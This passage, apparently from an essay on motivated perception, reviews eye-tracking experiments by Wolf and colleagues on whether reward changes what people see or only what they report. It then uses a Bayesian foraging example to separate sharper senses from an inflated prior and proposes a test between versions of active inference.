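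The later experiments address some of these objections. In the face–scene experiment, the money rewarded accuracy, the picture stayed on the screen for four seconds, and bets by teammates and opponents were predicted to have opposite effects. Schaffner and colleagues went further in some respects. The change they found was absent at untrained locations, as it should have been, and they tracked participants' eyes and excluded those who often looked away from the centre of the screen.

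The objection about judgement is harder to answer, because almost every study relies on people's reports of what they saw. Where people look is also a problem, because Firestone and Scholl's view allows goals to direct attention. Looking elsewhere changes what reaches the visual system, not how the system interprets it.

### Where people look and what they say

*Motivation biases behavior but not perception* (Wolf, Lappe and Riddell, 2026) addresses both problems. In one experiment, 20 people followed two moving dots with their eyes, one after the other, and said which was faster. The eyes follow the motion a person perceives, so eye movements measure perceived speed independently of the person's answer. Without special rewards, the eye movements and the answers agreed closely (r = 0.95).

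Wolf and colleagues then paid 10 cents for correctly saying that one dot (for example, the first) was faster, but only 1 cent for correctly saying that the other was. People's answers shifted towards the better-paid dot (d = 0.93, a large effect), but their eye movements didn't (d = 0.02).

This is good evidence that a reward can change what people say without changing what they see. It tests wishful seeing less directly than the face–scene experiment, in which bias cost people money. Here the reward depended on the answer, so someone who was unsure would earn more on average by choosing the 10-cent answer whenever it had more than a 1 in 11 chance of being right. The sample was also small, and the confidence interval for the eye movements (d from −0.42 to 0.46) does not rule out a moderate effect.

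Wolf and colleagues also offer an explanation of the face–scene results. In an experiment on 60 people, digits hidden in noise were worth more at one location than at another. People's eyes landed slightly closer to the more valuable location, and they tended to detect digits better where they looked. After accounting for gaze, Wolf and colleagues found that value made no difference to how well people could see.

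They then showed people blended pictures of faces and houses. People's gaze began to shift about a third of a second before what they saw switched between face and house. When people were made to look between the eyes, the picture needed to be only 43% face for the face and house to look equally strong, compared with 49% when they looked at a feature of the house.

So a person who hopes to see a face may look at the eyes and, as a result, see more of a face. But Wolf and colleagues offered no rewards for particular percepts in the experiments with blended pictures. They showed that reward can change where people look and that where people look can change what they see, but not that this explains all of the earlier effect. They also note that gaze and responses can alter activity in brain areas whose activity earlier studies took as evidence of motivated perception.

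### Sharper senses and wishful senses

Reward could change where the senses are precise or what the animal perceives as true. For example, reward could sharpen the foraging animal's sense of smell, so that it is right 90% of the time instead of 80%. Alternatively, hunger could raise the animal's prior for food from 0.2 to 0.6 while its sense of smell stays the same.

| | Ordinary nose, accurate prior | Sharper nose, accurate prior | Ordinary nose, inflated prior |
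|---|---|---|---|
| Believed chance of food after scent | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Actual chance of food after scent | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Average belief over all visits | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Actual frequency of food | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With the sharper nose, the animal is justifiably more confident after smelling the scent. Its beliefs still match the actual frequencies, so its model is as veridical as before and more informative. Only the inflated prior is a preference bias. An experimenter could distinguish an inflated prior from a sharper nose by comparing the animal's average belief with the actual frequency, since these stay equal when only precision changes.

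The change that Schaffner and colleagues found belongs in the middle column. It shows that goals affect how the senses use limited resources, but an agent with an unbiased model and limited resources would show the same effect. The face–scene experiment is a better candidate for the last column, because people there reported what they hoped for, to their own disadvantage. If that effect persisted when gaze was fixed and the measure didn't rely on people's answers, it would support a model in which preferences bias the estimate of the present.

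Such a test could combine the two designs. Participants would follow the dots with their eyes while a teammate's bet paid out according to which dot was actually faster. The version of active inference with a goal prior on the current state predicts that the eyes will speed up for the dot the participant hopes is faster. The standard discrete version predicts no such change, so Wolf and colleagues' result with the dots, even if it holds up, counts against only one of the two versions.
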